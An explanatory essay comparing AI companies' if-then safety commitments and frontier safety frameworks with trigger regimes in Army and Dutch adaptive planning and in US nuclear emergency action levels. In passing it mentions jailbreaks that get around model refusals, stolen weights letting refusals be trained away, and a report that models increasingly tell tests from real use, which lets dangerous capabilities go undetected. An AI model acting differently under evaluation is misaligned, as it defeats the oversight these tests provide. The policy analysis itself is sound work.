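# If-Then Commitments in AI and the Trigger Regimes of Other Risk Fields

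## What a trigger regime is and what an if-then commitment promises

A trigger regime is a set of rules that fixes in advance a condition to watch, the level at which to act, and the action to take. Nuclear plants, banks, public health agencies, export-control officials and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms all work under such regimes. Since 2023, some companies that develop advanced AI have published promises in the same form, usually known as if-then commitments. A company promises that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay developing or releasing the model if they are not. Each company has its own name for the document that holds its commitments, but the general term is "frontier safety framework".

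*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) examines one such commitment in detail. Holden Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea the year before. He wrote the example himself rather than taking it from a company's policy, so that commercial and legal considerations would not complicate it. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and through her has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

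### One commitment in full

The risk in the example is that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to misuse it. A capable enough model would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

The "if" is a capability that Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model has this capability when it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe the person as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience, and they define a substantial chance as something like more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

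The "then" restricts both release and storage. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, Karnofsky writes, that probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs.

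Reliable refusals and secure weights are each of little use alone. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even if a developer solved that problem completely, anyone who stole the weights could still train the refusals away. The same reasoning is a case against publishing the weights of a model past the tripwire, though Karnofsky treats that as an open question because openly released models also bring large benefits.

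If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can agree to the same one. Someone who expects the triggering capability next year also expects the safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond some testing.

### Six parts

Any trigger regime, in AI or elsewhere, has six parts, and a regime can be strong in one and nearly empty in another:

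- what is watched: the condition that someone tracks
- the threshold: the level of that condition at which the planned action is due
- who measures: the person or body that takes the reading
- who decides: the person or body with the authority to declare that the threshold has been met
- the response: the action due, and on whom the duty falls
- the lead time: the time between the trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent

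Sometimes nobody really decides. A mechanical trigger fires on a number alone, while a discretionary one needs an official's judgment.

Karnofsky's example depends on detecting a capability, which no one can observe directly in a model. Testers need a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do, to see whether the model is near or past a threshold. He starts from the experiment that would settle the question. Determined novices would get some money, basic equipment and the model, a comparable group would get everything except the model, and researchers would compare how many in each group succeed. No one can run that experiment, since success would mean a real weapon. Researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, so most testers use far easier methods, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

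If a model does worse on the easy tests than a person with a search engine, it is unlikely to replace an expert adviser and the developer can carry on. The developer learns little from a good score, because the model may have memorized similar questions, and answering questions is very different from guiding someone through months of practical work. A poor score may also understate what the model can do, since it might do better with different prompts, further training or more tools. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, so that the response is due when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

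By 2025 this lopsidedness had practical consequences. In May of that year Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company, described the episode in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the second *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. So the written threshold is a capability, but the companies have acted when their tests could no longer rule it out, which happens before the capability is reached, by an unknown margin.

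In 2024, AI developers mostly did both the measuring and the deciding themselves. Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain were also building tests, and some companies had promised to inform their boards and commission outside audits. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to fail when large commercial opportunities were at stake, and he wanted external auditors first and regulation later.

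The promised response looks firm as written. Of the twelve published frameworks covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting release, and eight state conditions for halting development. But Karnofsky had allowed from the start for escape clauses that let a company continue if a less careful rival were close to building something more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

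Karnofsky led that revision. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that the commitments were meant as a forcing function, since a company that has publicly tied a capability to a safeguard will try hard to have the safeguard ready to avoid embarrassment. He credits the policy with getting Anthropic to a level of jailbreak resistance it would not otherwise have reached. Still, anyone who read in 2024 that a developer should not "deploy or even store" an unprotected model could fairly have understood that as a promise to pause. He concedes that Anthropic is responsible for that impression of its own policy.

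In this example, the developer can lengthen the lead time by waiting to release its own model, whereas no one chooses when a flood arrives. But the developer can't control when thieves act or when a competitor releases something similar.

### Damage under way and damage foreseen

Trigger regimes differ most in how early they act. An observed-hazard trigger fires on signs that damage has begun or a protection is failing, as when officials evacuate a town because water is coming through the dike. An anticipatory trigger fires before damage has begun, on a forecast, a scenario or a tested property, as when officials evacuate the same town because a storm surge is forecast. A leak is harder to dispute than a forecast, which will sometimes be wrong, but it may leave the town only an hour to evacuate. An observed-hazard trigger can leave no useful lead time at all if it is set on a lagging indicator,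 a measure that worsens only after the underlying problem is well advanced.

The two types are not always easy to tell apart. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise*, a 2018 paper on New Zealand, proposes counting the floods that reach a set height within a monitoring period. Those floods are real events, but officials would count them as a sign that worse ones are coming, so that they can change course before flooding becomes intolerable. The method also includes an earlier signal to warn that the trigger is approaching.

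Anticipatory triggers for AI come in two main varieties. One relies on an input metric, a measure of what went into a system or of its hardware. This is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, a rule might apply to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The other variety, the capability trigger, fires on the result of a capability evaluation, before any harm has occurred. For example, "If the model helps novices outperform a control group on this set of tasks, restrict its release." The operation count is a single number and fairly hard to dispute, but it does not directly measure danger, as a capability evaluation tries to do with results that are open to dispute at every step. Developers can also combine the two, as Anthropic did in its first policy, which used growth in compute to decide when the next round of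 capability tests was due.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If-then commitments are an attempt to get around this by agreeing on a response now and carrying it out only if later evidence shows it is needed. That helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Karnofsky thinks that harms which build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting than by if-then commitments.

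### Signposts, triggers and pathways

Planners had been turning this kind of thinking into a method since the early 1990s, for problems unrelated to AI. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an approach that the research organization RAND developed for the US Army. The Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, and projecting current trends forward was no longer credible, especially after the Soviet Union collapsed. In RAND's approach, planners start from the existing plan, list the assumptions it rests on, and ask which of them could fail within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts to monitor, actions that might protect the assumption, and actions to prepare for its failure.

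The planners defined a signpost as an event or threshold that "clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption", but it can be hard to tell when an indication is clear. One assumption was that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability, and the United Nations might take over that role. They thought that neither a single UN intervention nor three interventions in the next four conflicts would show that this had happened. Someone would have to judge when there had been enough interventions. The planners also worried about deception, and preferred signposts that were difficult to fake.

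Signposts were easier to set for technology. If a plan assumed that American long-range weapons would stay effective, planners could watch for demonstrations of countermeasures. The time from a demonstration to a working system in the field is fairly well known, so they could also estimate when a countermeasure would be in use. This is the closest parallel in the 1993 report to a capability evaluation, since a demonstration shows what a technology can do before anyone uses it in earnest. But the Army would be watching demonstrations that others chose to hold, whereas an AI developer runs the test itself and can do so on a schedule. Dewar and colleagues also noted that some threats come without warning, as the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war did, and concluded that such cases call for immediate preparation.

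A signpost alerts planners to a change without necessarily committing them to respond. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997), a study for the Dutch government, built on the Army method and paired signposts with triggers for contingency plans. It also included limits beyond which the government should rethink the whole policy. Warren Walker and colleagues brought the framework into the academic literature in 2001. In its eventual form, a signpost is the information to track, and a trigger is the critical value of that information beyond which a prepared action should begin.

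In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) added the question of how long a policy will work. They reasoned that any policy eventually stops meeting its objectives as conditions change, and they call that moment an adaptation tipping point, or the policy's sell-by date. Planners estimate the date under many scenarios and draw a map, similar to a metro map, of the policies they could switch to at each point.

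They tried this on fresh water from the IJsselmeer, the large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands in dry periods. One criterion for success was a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. Based on expert judgment and earlier modelling, they estimated that the current policy would last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add roughly 10 more. Raising the lake's level substantially would not be necessary before about 2080, but the government would have to restrict building outside the dikes well before then to keep that option open. Newer modelling in the same paper extended the 30 years to about 50. Their method needs only a rough date, but they also write that better estimates of sell-by dates will depend on computer modelling.

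Two of their practical findings apply to any trigger regime. The trigger has to come before the sell-by date by at least the time the response takes to carry out. The most important quantity may also be a poor one to watch. Peak river flow causes floods, but it varies so much from year to year that a real trend could take a long time to show. Land use, population and sea level change gradually and are easier to follow, so Haasnoot and colleagues suggested using the area of farmland and the choice of crops as a trigger for changes in water demand.

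It is much less certain how well such plans perform. Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Twenty years later Haasnoot and colleagues quoted the remark and tested their own method on a simplified version of a real decision. The literature also contains little about who has authority over signposts and triggers. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to settle early who would monitor each signpost, since it might be another organization, but Haasnoot and colleagues leave it largely to the political process to determine how a government declares that a trigger has been met.

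Trigger regimes in force need named officials, legal powers and someone to answer for a missed signal. Several fields had worked under such arrangements for decades before any AI company published a commitment. The question is which of the six parts those fields had before 2023, and which, if any, had no precedent.

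## How AI developers' commitments were drafted and which models they name

Between September 2023 and May 2024, a nonprofit, three AI companies and then a group of sixteen companies wrote the texts that gave if-then commitments their standard form. The three companies have since replaced their first versions, but those versions remain the best evidence of where the ideas came from because the companies credited their sources in them. Only Anthropic named a regime in another field as its model, and it adopted only part of that regime.

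### From an idea to a policy

In 2023 METR was still a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, recalled in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR first formulated the request to companies in early 2023, with advice from Christiano and others.

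Karnofsky writes that there was little discussion of ideas like if-then commitments before late 2023. His work with METR and his marriage to Anthropic's president give him a stake in that history. The records from earlier that year mostly support him, since they are few and come largely from the same circle. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, prepared a talk with Lawrence Chan called *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023). In May, researchers published a paper on testing models for extreme risks, which Karnofsky cites as an early example. That month he was also circulating a template for an if-then safety standard. His statement is about AI, but planners in other fields had been pairing signposts with prepared actions for thirty years.

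Anthropic (2023) put the first company policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, into effect on September 19. It described the policy as in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. A week later, ARC Evals published its own general description of what such a policy should be.

That account, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, lists five components of a good policy:

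- limits: the observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections: the current safeguards that are needed to contain the risk
- evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs
- response: readiness to pause if the protections can't be improved quickly
- accountability: ways for others to check that the developer is keeping its word

METR says the policies were designed as a step that safety-minded companies could take themselves, not with policymakers in mind. It added a passage on this after readers worried that it was offering company policies as a substitute for regulation. METR also attaches conditions to the escape clause for a developer with less careful rivals. Before using it, the developer would have to exhaust other ways to prevent the risk and tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer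 safe.

In its post, METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Painter with help on framing and language. It names no nuclear, aviation, financial or public-health regime as a model, and looks to outside institutions only for later enforcement, such as through audits, regulation and treaties.

### Anthropic's first policy, step by step

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards for storing a model and for letting anyone use it. Each level also includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

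| Level | What the model can do | Storing the model | Using or releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, such as a chess program | No requirement | No requirement |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Current good practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
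| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early ability to act and copy itself autonomously | Theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists, and expensive for states | No catastrophic misuse found in attempts by world-class experts |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic first trains an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

A model's level depends on how much it adds to what people can already do with search engines and textbooks, so the level could fall if society's defenses against biological attack improved, for example. Anthropic excluded other companies' models from this baseline, reasoning that another developer's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. It also counted any capability that extra training could bring out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost, because someone who stole the model could do the same. Training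 a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does not lower its level.

The autonomy threshold had the most concrete numbers. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and another was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. The testers would spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change. It gave no such numbers for misuse and acknowledged disagreement about which misuse threats mattered and how to test for them.

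Anthropic promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the training compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic estimated it from performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The fourfold threshold therefore partly tracks general ability, though it is stated in terms of compute.

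Anthropic set its buffer at about six times in effective compute to cover the gap between rounds of tests. If a dangerous capability would appear at 600 units, the tests should start to trigger at about 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger them, but the next round would come at 396 units, four times as much, and would. The model would still be below the danger level by a factor of about 1.5, which leaves some room to keep training while the testers finish. If the buffer were smaller than the interval between rounds, a model could pass one round and reach the dangerous capability before the next.

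The buffer works only if the dangerous capability is about six times further on, and Anthropic gave no calculation to show that. The company described the 50 percent pass mark as a conservative choice that implements the buffer. The buffer also depends on predicting when specific skills will arrive. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered that November by Anthropic's chief executive, say that general improvement is predictable but the arrival of specific skills is very hard to predict.

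The buffer is also a ratio, not a length of time. Amodei estimated that available computation grows about eightfold a year. At that rate a sixfold increase takes about ten months, but one large training run could reach it much faster. Anthropic's lead time would therefore depend on how fast it chose to scale.

The policy then sets out what happens when the tests fire:

1. If the storage safeguards for the next level are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training.
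2. If they are not ready, Anthropic pauses training and investigates whether the tests were too cautious.
3. If the tests were too cautious, it writes new ones and updates the policy before resuming.
4. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its storage safeguards in place.
5. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and its senior executives consider deleting them.

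If a model that customers were already using turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review the existing uses, though it expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments.

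Anthropic's own staff do the measuring and make the decisions. A designated officer reports each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. The board must approve any change to the policy. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its early guesses about ASL-4.

### What Anthropic took from biosafety

Anthropic wrote that it modeled its levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to the danger of the organisms handled. Amodei told the UK summit that he had devised the AI levels himself and had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months.

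AI Safety Levels (ASLs) keep the tiered structure of biosafety levels, in which greater danger requires stricter precautions. As in biosafety, a level refers primarily to the precautions, and "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model that needs ASL-3 precautions.

Anthropic pointed out that the comparison with biosafety fails at the higher levels, because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. It therefore defined only the next level and promised to define the one after that in time, an approach it compared to building an airplane while flying it. It also expected that AI would need levels beyond the fourth. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic contrasted the "relatively stable" biosafety system with the rapid revision that AI would require.

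The scheduled tests, the buffer and the pause, which make the policy a trigger regime, have a different origin, and Anthropic did not attribute them to biosafety. In the announcement, Anthropic credits ARC Evals with originating the broader framework that inspired its approach, and thanks it particularly for its help with evaluations of autonomy.

The announcement also compares the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. This comparison appears in a passage assuring business customers that the policy would not disrupt the products they were using, so it seems meant more to reassure them than to explain the policy's design. Six weeks later, Amodei used cars as a contrast, asking the summit to imagine that each new model of car might spontaneously develop a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. Carmakers generally know which features they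 are testing, whereas AI developers have to look for abilities that nobody designed.

The safeguards draw more on outside sources than the triggers do. Anthropic based its security commitments on a then-forthcoming RAND report on protecting model weights, and its sketch of ASL-4 security refers to the standards for facilities that hold top secret information. Painter said in 2025 that RAND's report had strongly influenced many companies' policies. He described METR's work on the capability thresholds as deriving each one from first principles.

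### A name for the commitments

None of these September texts uses the phrase "if-then commitments". Karnofsky credits it to a paper that he links to without naming, very probably the short consensus paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023). Its two dozen authors include leading AI researchers and a few scholars from law, history and psychology. They urged major AI companies to promptly set out the safety measures the companies would take if they found "specific red-line capabilities" in their systems. They saw these commitments as a way to bridge the time until regulation was complete, and wanted them to be independently scrutinized.

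In this paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cite pharmaceuticals, financial systems and nuclear energy as areas where society needs governance and uses it effectively to reduce risk. They use these examples to show that governance works in general, and do not discuss how a bank regulator or a nuclear plant decides when to act. They also propose capability triggers directly to governments, recommending that regulators adopt safety standards that depend on what a model can do and be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities.

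Before its summit, the British government asked AI companies about their policies in nine areas of safety, including "Responsible Capability Scaling". Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces the answers the company sent on October 5, about two weeks after publishing its own policy.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model received one rating before safeguards and another after. According to METR's comparison of the early policies, OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated high or lower.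 A model rated high before safeguards could therefore be released if safeguards lowered its rating to medium or below.

OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It also planned to forecast how the risks would develop, so that it had enough time to prepare security and safety measures. OpenAI's statement of the framework's central thesis calls for "science-based determinations" of when it is safe to proceed and does not appeal to any other industry's rules.

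On May 17, 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced its Frontier Safety Framework, which it said followed the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling. The framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. There were seven of these levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

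DeepMind's testing schedule resembles Anthropic's but leaves less room for error. According to the same post, DeepMind intended to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with a buffer of at least sixfold. With the minimum buffer, a model just below the warning level in one round of tests could be just below the critical level by the next, leaving almost no margin for the time that testing takes. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had specified which safeguards went with which level, while DeepMind would decide case by case until it had worked out a mapping.

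Google DeepMind was the third company to make if-then commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* cites the British government's guidance on frontier AI safety, METR's post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. All four are about AI and were less than a year old when DeepMind published its framework.

At a summit in Seoul a few days later, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each was to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with input from trusted actors including home governments where appropriate. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Seoul text defines thresholds in terms of risk, whereas the earlier company documents defined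 them in terms of capability. A company can measure a capability with a test, but to know whether a risk is intolerable it must also judge who might misuse the model and how much harm would follow. Most signatories that published frameworks still used capability thresholds. Painter counted up to 20 signatories by February 2025 and described the result as a "pseudo-standard".

### The case studies Karnofsky commissioned

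The people behind these texts had considered other industries. On May 26, 2023, four months before METR's post, Karnofsky published *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, which offered money from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy for studies of their safety standards. That was early enough to influence the first policies, but METR had already begun to develop the idea.

Karnofsky asked especially about high-stakes standards, such as those for nuclear safety, airlines, chemical plants, drugs and biosafety. He thought financial regulation was promising because financial risks, like those of AI, are hard to see and assess. He also wanted examples more complex than a checklist, in which a strong sign of a dangerous property would require more safeguards than a weak one, and pointed to the system US regulators use to rate large financial institutions. So at least one contributor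 to the founding texts was looking for precedents for the if-then structure itself.

Several dozen studies resulted. The list Karnofsky released with *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (2024) includes work on American nuclear power regulation, the Federal Aviation Administration, international bank capital rules, bank stress tests and the US program that controls dangerous pathogens. He found the studies informative but had not yet written up his reflections, so it is hard to trace any particular feature of the commitments to them.

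Most of his questions were about how a standard becomes established: who writes it, who audits it, what it costs and why companies comply. He also asked how far people had developed each standard ahead of the risks it was meant to reduce, and how far only after something had gone wrong.

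## Nuclear plants: emergency action levels

An emergency action level is a reading or event, chosen in advance, that requires a nuclear power plant's staff to declare an emergency of a particular severity. Every operating plant in the United States must include a scheme of these levels in its emergency plan, according to *Emergency Action Level Development*, published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nuclear safety was among the fields Karnofsky wanted studied in 2023. The plants' scheme has all six parts of a trigger regime, and it took its present form after an accident in which officials misread a number and acted on it.

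### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The valve's lamp in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. No gauge showed the water level around the core. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes, and the operators, believing the system held too much water, cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

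The plant's owner had defined a general emergency as an incident that could have serious radiological consequences for the public, which left much to judgment. The station manager declared one at 7:24, more than three hours into the accident, after a very high reading from a radiation monitor at the top of the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny. It reported that October that "an atmosphere of almost total confusion" had dominated the response. On the third day, NRC staff had just calculated that a release they feared would produce about 1,200 millirem per hour at ground level. Moments later they heard of a reading of 1,200 millirem per hour at the plant, and they recommended an evacuation. A helicopter crew had taken the reading directly above the plant's vent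 stack, so it did not show the dose rate on the ground. The governor then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and roughly 140,000 people left the area.

The commission also found that the NRC had given emergency planning a low priority. The agency did not require a state to have an approved emergency plan before licensing a plant there, and Pennsylvania had no approved plan. The plant's owner had to plan only for a radius of about two miles. During the crisis, counties drew up evacuation plans for 10 miles and then 20 miles.

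The NRC had already started on a remedy. In September 1979, a month before the commission reported, it issued draft guidelines on emergency action levels (NUREG-0610), which sorted plant events into four classes and gave examples of each. In 1980 the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency included the guidelines in NUREG-0654, their joint criteria for emergency plans. New regulations that year required every plant to have a classification scheme. The two lower classes were meant to give early notice of small events that could become serious if an operator made a mistake or more equipment failed.

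### Four classes and their triggers

The industry now writes the detailed guidance, and the NRC reviews and endorses it. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), publishes it as NEI 99-01. NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, a draft of the seventh revision, lists a task force of five people, three of them from utilities. It covers large reactors whose safety systems depend on pumps and power, like those at most American plants.

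| Class | State of the plant | Radiation expected off the site | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining | None that needs a response | Operating staff move to a state of readiness |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may have | A small fraction of the federal guideline | Emergency staff stand ready; authorities receive current information |
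| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Below the guideline beyond the site boundary | Response centers open; monitoring teams go out; evacuation staff report for duty |
| General Emergency | Substantial core damage is happening or imminent, and containment could fail | Above the guideline beyond the immediate site | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

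The guideline is the Environmental Protection Agency's "protective action guide", a projected dose at which the agency recommends measures such as evacuation. For the early phase of an accident, the guide is 1 to 5 rem (1,000 to 5,000 millirem). The top three emergency classes also cover armed attacks on the plant, and a security threat can qualify as an Unusual Event.

Each class has a list of initiating conditions, which are events or states serious enough to belong to it. Each initiating condition has one or more emergency action levels, which NEI defines as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable" thresholds. Each plant sets these before any emergency by filling in blanks in NEI's generic text with its own instruments and values, as part of a scheme that the NRC reviews. Operators must be able to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. NEI therefore advises against a trigger such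 as "off-scale high", because a broken instrument can give that reading, and wants each value to fall within the instrument's calibrated range.

For example, the initiating condition for an Alert over a release of radioactive gas is an off-site dose of more than 10 millirem to the whole body or 50 millirem to the thyroid. Operators can determine that this condition is met from a radiation monitor reading above a set value for 15 minutes, a dose calculation using the actual weather, or a field measurement at or beyond a named point that is expected to continue for an hour. A single reading from a helicopter above the stack would not count.

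NEI sorts the triggers into three kinds:

- symptom-based: a quantity that instruments measure over a range, such as core temperature or coolant level
- barrier-based: the state of the physical barriers between the radioactive fuel and the environment
- event-based: a particular occurrence, such as an earthquake or a toxic gas release

Once the plant's operators have indications that an action level has been exceeded, the crew has 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare an emergency. If the trigger depends on an analysis, such as a chemistry sample, the 15 minutes start when the result is available. If the trigger specifies a duration, the 15 minutes run concurrently with it, and the crew should declare as soon as it's clear that the condition will last that long.

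A crew may correct a fault before anyone declares an emergency. In NEI's example, a reactor shuts down and the backup pumps that feed the steam generators fail to start. Heat builds up and the plant meets the condition for an Alert. If an operator then starts the pumps by hand and the problem clears before the declaration, the plant doesn't declare that Alert. NEI says the 15 minutes allowed for declaring an emergency are not a grace period for repairs, but a crew working on a repair may be slow to classify the event.

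### Two barriers lost

Radioactive material has to pass three barriers to escape from a reactor: the metal cladding around the fuel, the coolant system that encloses the core, and the containment building. Any one of them, if it stays intact, prevents a significant release. Operators classify each barrier as intact, potentially lost or lost, and look up the combination:

- If the cladding or the coolant system is lost or potentially lost, they declare an Alert.
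- If any two barriers are lost or potentially lost, they declare a Site Area Emergency.
- If two are lost and the third is lost or potentially lost, they declare a General Emergency.

Suppose a pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, and the emergency cooling system can't keep up. The crew counts the coolant system as lost because of the leak. Sensors above the core show temperatures over 1,200°F, so the crew counts the cladding as lost too. Pressure in the containment building rises past its design limit, so containment counts as a potential loss even though it is still holding.

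Meanwhile, the plant's radiation specialists calculate the dose at the site boundary, assuming containment leaks no more than its design allows. Suppose they get 300 millirem. The dose thresholds are 100 millirem for a Site Area Emergency and 1,000 for a General Emergency, so the dose alone would make this a Site Area Emergency, but the barrier rule makes it a General Emergency. The crew declares the highest class any trigger gives, so measures to protect the public begin while the release is still small.

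NEI's reason is that the containment building now holds a large amount of radioactive material and the energy to drive it out. The dose calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about leakage, and studies of severe accidents found it hard to predict whether containment will hold once the core is badly damaged. NEI concludes that an intact containment building alone does not justify staying below a General Emergency.

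### Losing AC power

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and at most American plants the main pumps that remove the heat run on alternating current from the grid or backup generators. If a plant at or near its operating temperature loses all AC power for more than 15 minutes, the crew must declare a Site Area Emergency. At that point the fuel is probably undamaged, no radioactive material has escaped, and the readings used for the barrier and radiation triggers may all be normal.

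NEI attributes this placement to its review of several probabilistic risk assessments, each for a particular plant, in which analysts trace the chains of failures that could damage a core and estimate how often each would happen. A long loss of all AC power was a major contributor to the estimated frequency of core damage at many plants, so NEI put it in the second-highest class and put events that could lead to it in the two lower ones. The NRC's 1980 guidance already had a very similar trigger, so the studies may have confirmed the class more than they set it. During the event, operators only need to know whether the power is on and how long it has been off, and don't calculate a probability.

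The same loss is much less serious when the plant is already cold. NEI (2024) deleted a trigger for being down to a single source of AC power in that state, explaining in its change summary for the final revision that plenty of water is available and the risk is low.

### Fukushima and the fuel pools

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan caused 11 reactors to shut down automatically. The tsunami that followed, estimated at more than 14 meters at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, knocked out most of the plant's electrical power, and three reactor cores were damaged. The accident followed the path that the AC-power trigger is designed for. It also exposed a gap involving the pools where plants keep used fuel under water. The pools at Fukushima lost their cooling but kept enough water to protect the fuel. Nobody could be sure of that at the time, and the NRC's chairman told Congress that one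 of them was dry.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every American plant to install reliable water-level instruments in its fuel pools, with a backup instrument, independent power and a display that staff could reach after a severe accident. Plants had to identify three levels: enough water for the normal cooling system, enough to shield a person standing beside the pool, and a level at which the fuel is still covered but adding water can't wait. NEI then based emergency triggers on these levels. Water falling to the second level is an Alert, and falling to the third is a Site Area Emergency. If the crew can't restore the water to the third level within 60 minutes, it is a General Emergency.

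The regulator first required plants to install the instruments, and the triggers that rely on them came afterward. The new triggers cover a kind of damage that did not happen at Fukushima, so triggers can be added after a near miss as well as after an accident.

### Declaring too late and too early

Three Mile Island's operators had plenty of alarms and still didn't recognize what was happening, and NEI has since designed its guidance to account for that kind of failure. Control room operators are the first to use the classification chart, and they may be busy with other critical tasks and have little help. NEI warns against relying on their memory under stress and suggests notes in the operating procedures that remind them to check the chart. Under NEI's guidance, if staff discover that the plant met an action level earlier without anyone noticing but no longer does, they don't declare an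 emergency, but they must report it to the NRC within an hour.

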